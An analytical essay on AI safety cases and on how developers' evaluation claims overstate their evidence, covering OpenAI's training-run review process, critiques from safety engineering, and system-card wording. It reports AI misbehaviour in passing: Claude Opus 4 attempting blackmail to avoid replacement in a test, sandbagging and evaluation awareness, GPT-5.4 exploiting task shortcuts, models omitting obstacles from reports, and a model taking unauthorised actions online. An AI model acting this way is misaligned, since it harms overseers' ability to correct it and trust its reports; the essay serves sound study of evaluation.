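Most of these proposals concern the decision to deploy a model, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, concerns training. OpenAI now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that anyone can yet make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

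OpenAI had put its largest planned run of this kind on hold during the summer before the guidelines. It used smaller runs to study how its models behaved and to check its safeguards. Smaller runs are a sensible way to gather evidence, but relying on them requires an argument that the larger model will behave like the smaller ones. Lee and colleagues warn that behaviour can change qualitatively with scale.

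*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes the review process. The documentation must cover alignment training, containment of the model and real-time monitoring. A different team member then writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the case, with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, review the result, and each of them can veto the run.

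Under this arrangement, each reviewer's approval is necessary but not sufficient. If a flawed case has a 60% chance of getting past each of three reviewers, and they judge independently, it has a 22% chance of getting past all of them. But all three work for the same company and read the same documents, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the chance could be close to 60%.

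The guidelines also cover what happens if the safety case fails later. According to 卜, if staff discover a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately start its procedure for pausing every affected run. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time. These rules make some of the recorded doubts useful in practice, because staff know in advance which discoveries should stop the work.

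### What safety engineers find missing

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the established method. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. Most proposals for AI instead involve testing a finished model and arguing that it is safe to deploy because the tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft safety, which they say comes from engineering decisions throughout development, not from the fact that an aircraft didn't crash in a test.

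The criticism applies to much of the early work, but not all of it. Balesni and colleagues wrote that a scheming model could do harm during training, and that developers should apply their arguments at every stage. OpenAI's guidelines go further toward what Feakins and colleagues recommend. But a record of careful decisions is weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an aircraft, because aircraft engineers can often calculate what a design change will do, while AI developers usually have to train the model to find out. AI developers need both these records and tests, and tests will probably remain the larger part of an AI safety case for some time.

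Feakins and colleagues also find Clymer and colleagues' analysis of hazards too narrow, because it covers only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model that pursues a badly specified goal might cause trivial harm in one setting and a disaster in another, and it is unclear at what point the analysis would include this fault. Safety engineers keep a *hazard log*, a running record of known hazards and the work remaining on each. Logging a fault while it is still minor gives the developer more time to fix it.

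Bowen and colleagues described British military standards as requiring only a single compelling safety case, after which testing could stop. Feakins and colleagues object that the evaluation of military equipment continues after its release, until it goes out of service.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some 30 years. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what their writers already believe.

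Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with *risk cases* so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues recommend having both. Outside experts would write a risk case against the developer's safety case, and the regulator would hear both sides as if the AI system were on trial. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to fund these experts so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

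Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them as a replacement rather than a supplement. Both are weak objections to an adversarial hearing, which differs from the arrangement the ministry rejected. The dissenting report in OpenAI's guidelines is a smaller version of such a hearing. Its author knows the training run better than an outsider would, but is also a colleague of the people whose work is under review.

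It is hard to say how well safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they prevent accidents, and such evidence is difficult to collect when accidents are rare. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Their opinion is some evidence that safety cases work, but it could also result from confirmation bias.

### Numbers without a track record

The 95% in the cyber case was an assumption, and real developers have little basis for such figures. If a developer is well calibrated, about one in 20 of the claims it holds with 95% confidence will be false. To check this, outsiders would need to see many of its sub-claims turn out true or false, and no such record exists for frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues treat probabilities as an optional part of a safety case. Balesni and colleagues think current estimates would very likely be miscalibrated, though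 they find it helpful to break the risk into factors.

Because the factors are multiplied, small errors in them can produce a large error in the result. In the scheming example, if the true values of the second and third factors are each three times the developer's estimates, the risk is 3.6% instead of 0.4%.

Very low limits are even harder to support. Suppose that 100 models as capable as the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch were each used for a year without causing a catastrophe. By the rule of three, this record would be compatible with an annual risk of up to about 3%, which is 300,000 times the limit in the sketch. The developer would have to make up the difference with arguments that the model can't or won't cause such harm, and somebody would again have to judge how much confidence to place in those arguments.

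Rough figures are still useful for showing that a case is too weak. If the developer's own experts are only 80% sure that the safeguards work, an argument that depends on the safeguards can't justify more than 80% confidence, however good the other evidence is. Using figures to show that a case is strong enough is much riskier, because every estimate must be about right and the list of sub-claims must be complete.

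### Models for which nobody can write an adequate case

Current safety cases may be unable to cover the most capable models. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 arguments for practicality, strength and ability to scale to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of systems with significantly more dangerous capabilities. Balesni and colleagues thought that developers had not yet confidently satisfied many of the assumptions behind the paper's arguments. OpenAI's description of the safety case as an aspiration suggests that the problem was still unsolved in September 2026.

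Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. The worry makes sense where a company must produce a convincing argument before it can release its product, because its staff then have a reason to write as advocates. Feakins and colleagues reply that, in established practice, the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

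An unfinished safety case can still be useful as a list of gaps. Balesni and colleagues use theirs partly to identify the research developers would need to complete the argument. The lack of an adequate case doesn't show that a model is dangerous, since a safe model may be hard to analyse. The traditional presumption of danger, if applied strictly, would still stop such a model.

OpenAI's guidelines are less strict. They require documentation and treat a full safety case as the ideal, so a training run can continue on an argument that falls short of one. The protection this gives will depend on whether the leaders with a veto use it when a necessary step has little support, even if the rest of the case is strong.

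## Published claims that say more than their tests show

Few people outside a company read its full argument for releasing a model. Most see a news story, a sentence from the launch post, or the summary of the *system card* (the report a developer publishes with a new model). Each retelling can leave out a condition that the original result depended on.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating safety evaluations as experiments and asking, as in a biologists' journal club, what the researchers actually measured and what claims that supports. For example, if treated cells contain less of a protein than untreated ones, the treatment may stop cells from making the protein, or the cells may be breaking it down faster. The measurement is sound, but it takes another experiment to determine which explanation is correct.

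AI tests leave the same kind of gap. A model that finds errors testers have added to published laboratory protocols can't necessarily help someone work out why an experiment failed. The format of a test also matters, since many people who can't name the capital of Laos could pick Vientiane from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome. Batalis isn't criticizing the tests, which can be well designed and still support only a narrow claim.

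### Five kinds of overstatement

Developers sometimes fail to observe an ability and conclude that the model lacks it. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" of making weapons of mass destruction. It published results from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison, and mentioned open-ended red-teaming. The model may well have lacked the ability, but multiple-choice tests don't measure whether anyone makes progress through these stages. Anthropic worded a similar finding better in September 2026, when it wrote that it had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Readers can see that this claim rests on a search and ask how thorough the search was.

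The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised the same problem about the alignment results in the Claude 4 system card, asking whether Anthropic would have observed anything different if the model had been deceptive. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that it was, but mostly for reasons that were not in the card. If the prior probability of deception were 10%, and a deceptive model were 90% as likely as an honest one to produce the same clean results, those results would lower the probability only to 9.1%.

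Readers can also mistake a result about a model for a result about the whole product. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 that it had not trained to refuse could run a covert online influence campaign. The score fell in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as "inconclusive" because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. This careful claim avoids the converse error, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the capability. A headline such as "Claude runs influence campaigns" would leave out both the simulated targets and the safeguards on the public product.

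The opposite mistake is to credit a model with safety that comes from the system around it. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) expects this mistake when a report emphasises only results with safeguards. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, because the site gives the model safety instructions. A business that builds its own chatbot on the same model can't assume the same improvement without similar instructions.

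Comparisons between models cause a different problem, because a ranking of one company's models can be correct even if none of them is safe. OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model" when releasing it. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gives this as an example of an important claim that isn't a benchmark result. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built.

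A better score doesn't guarantee less harm in total. If a new model cheats on one task in 1,000 and its predecessor cheated on two, but people give the new one five times as many tasks, there will be two and a half times as many cases of cheating.

Similar scores can also be hard to interpret. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the safety highlights of OpenAI's November system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and infers from the similar scores that developers are losing ground. This inference is plausible, but evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is.

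A fourth kind of overstatement is to treat an outside evaluator's involvement as an endorsement. In the summary of its September card, Anthropic assessed the risk from automated AI research as low and added that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Such findings could also be consistent with a higher risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered slightly older models. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Someone who had read the September sentence as approval of all Anthropic's reasoning about automated research would not have expected the second judgement.

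Two reviews by the same evaluator can also rest on very different evidence. For the November review, METR saw a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The caution in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies to all such arrangements.

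The last kind of claim infers low risk from compliance with a policy. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" for biological weapons, so its policy did not require the company's stronger protections. Anthropic published scores but mostly didn't explain what the mark on each test meant or which tests the decision depended on. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 lacked the ability. Even if Anthropic was right that the model fell below the threshold, the risk was low only if the threshold was in the right place.

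### Alarming results that people overstate

The most familiar example of the opposite error is from May 2025. One reader summed up the coverage as "Claude blackmailed the developers who tried to replace him". In the test, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Company emails implied that the model would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only attempt blackmail or accept its replacement. It often attempted blackmail, but no real developer was involved. Like other results from contrived scenarios, this one doesn't show how often the model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use. The same reader found only a few lines about the test in the system card, and such a short report may have made the result easier to exaggerate.

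Experts can overstate alarming results too. Mowshowitz concludes from the increase in evaluation awareness between two versions of Astra that it is safe to assume that, without a change of course, "future Astras are always eval aware". This is defensible as a cautious rule for reading future test results, but an increase between two models is weak support for a prediction. News stories about the GAO tests also encouraged readers to conclude too much by describing the chatbots' attack plans as "viable", although nobody had tried to carry them out.

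It would be wrong to say that the models "escaped" in the incidents described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), because they already had internet access. In the company's hacking exercises, they had been given access by mistake. In a separate incident, the UK's AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. The incidents are good evidence of a fault in the models, but weak evidence about the public product, because the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards each time. Anthropic blamed both the models' alignment and its own operational security.

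| Published wording | Strongest wording the evidence supports | Where the overstatement arises |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress" | Our tests did not establish that the model can take someone through these stages | The company's report |
| Anthropic: the influence campaign result is "inconclusive" | The published wording | Only in a retelling that applies the result to the public product |
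| OpenAI: Astra is its "most aligned model" | Astra did better overall than our earlier models on the alignment tests we ran | The launch claim |
| Anthropic: METR's findings are "consistent with this assessment" | METR's tests gave us no reason to abandon our view that this risk is low | The card's summary, if readers take it as approval |
| Anthropic: Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" | We judged that our policy did not require stronger protections for this model | The company's report |
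| A reader: "Claude blackmailed the developers" | In a fictional scenario with only two options, Claude Opus 4 often attempted blackmail | The coverage |
| Mowshowitz: future Astras are "always eval aware" | The newer Astra showed more evaluation awareness, so its test results are harder to interpret | The commentary |

### Stein-Perlman's critique and the reports of late 2026

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their test results, which often seemed strong, indicated safety. His examples included the claims about Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model. The model matched or substantially beat human experts on three of them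 and did well on the fourth, which OpenAI thought was reaching saturation. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores put o3 just short of the threshold instead of past it. Meta said that it had tested Llama 4 for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, but it didn't share the results.

Stein-Perlman also thought the companies' scores were often too low. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. For comparison, a model with a 15% chance of success on each attempt has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. On part of another research benchmark, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6.

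OpenAI may have been right about o3, given the null result of the 2025 laboratory trial. But that doesn't answer Stein-Perlman's complaint that OpenAI's conclusion did not follow from the evidence it had published. He wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and thought this should be easy.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 largely achieves the first of these. In its argument about misaligned models, Anthropic states how confident it is in many of its claims, from "somewhat likely" to "very unlikely", and lists ways it could be wrong, such as that the models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes or that their behaviour may change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, admits he was wrong to doubt the value of these reports, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

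The second request still lacks a full answer. Anthropic improved on 2025 by explaining why it placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for new biological weapons despite high virology scores, but readers can't tell what score would have changed its conclusion. The card for Mythos 5.2 has a similar gap. It doesn't estimate how evaluation awareness affects behaviour, an omission cheema criticised. Comparing companies also remains difficult because, as Campsie and colleagues point out, developers often test different things and may use different tools or settings even when they report the same benchmark.

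### Guidance on reporting results

Two developers published advice in 2026 that would prevent some of these errors. In its November guidance on designing, running and reporting safety evaluations, Anthropic warns that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it". It reduces a safety evaluation to whether the model did the right thing, given a specific input. On that definition, a good result supports a claim about the inputs tested. Calling the model "safe" requires a further argument that other inputs would give similar results.

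OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to specify which claim a test is meant to support. A test may estimate what a model can do, measure how well a safeguard holds, or compare several models, and each purpose needs a different set-up. For example, giving every model the same tools makes the comparison fair but may understate what one of them could do with better tools. If a model's score is still rising when the testers reach their budget, they should report that score as a lower bound.

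OpenAI wants evaluators to report how they checked for misleading results. METR's first analysis of GPT-5.4 suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting shortcuts. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

The playbook includes a good example of a careful claim. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag when it had reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to block its deployment or make it unlearn what it knew. The model still scored 100% on two versions of one test and 99.6% on another task. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment, compared with 0% in the control samples. OpenAI reported "little behavioral evidence of strategic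 underperformance" and cited the awareness figure as a reason for caution. The result doesn't support the stronger claim that GPT-5.5 never sandbags, since the model may have answered correctly only because it recognised the test.

OpenAI leaves open how outside evaluators should assess misalignment, so the playbook gives little help with a claim like "most aligned model".

### The developers' side

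Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, before anyone can prove it safe. If they waited for proof, they would never release anything. "We judge the risk to be acceptable" is a legitimate conclusion from incomplete evidence.

Their reports also often include unwelcome results. In the September card, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the hacking incidents. It also said Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than Opus 5 in overall misaligned behaviour. OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. It also disclosed that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and that it had adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests in response. The launch posts leave out most of these results.

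Developers also draw on evidence they can't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Samadi accepts that no system card can reproduce the full internal record, but wants readers to be able to reconstruct the main steps from the test to the judgement about risk. Unpublished evidence can justify a company's decision, but it gives outsiders little reason for confidence unless someone independent has examined it. Anthropic hopes evaluators with deep access will do this. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of such evaluations and the field's independence. METR's November review is encouraging about independence, because METR published its disagreement about the early warning threshold even though Anthropic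 had the right to redact non-public information.
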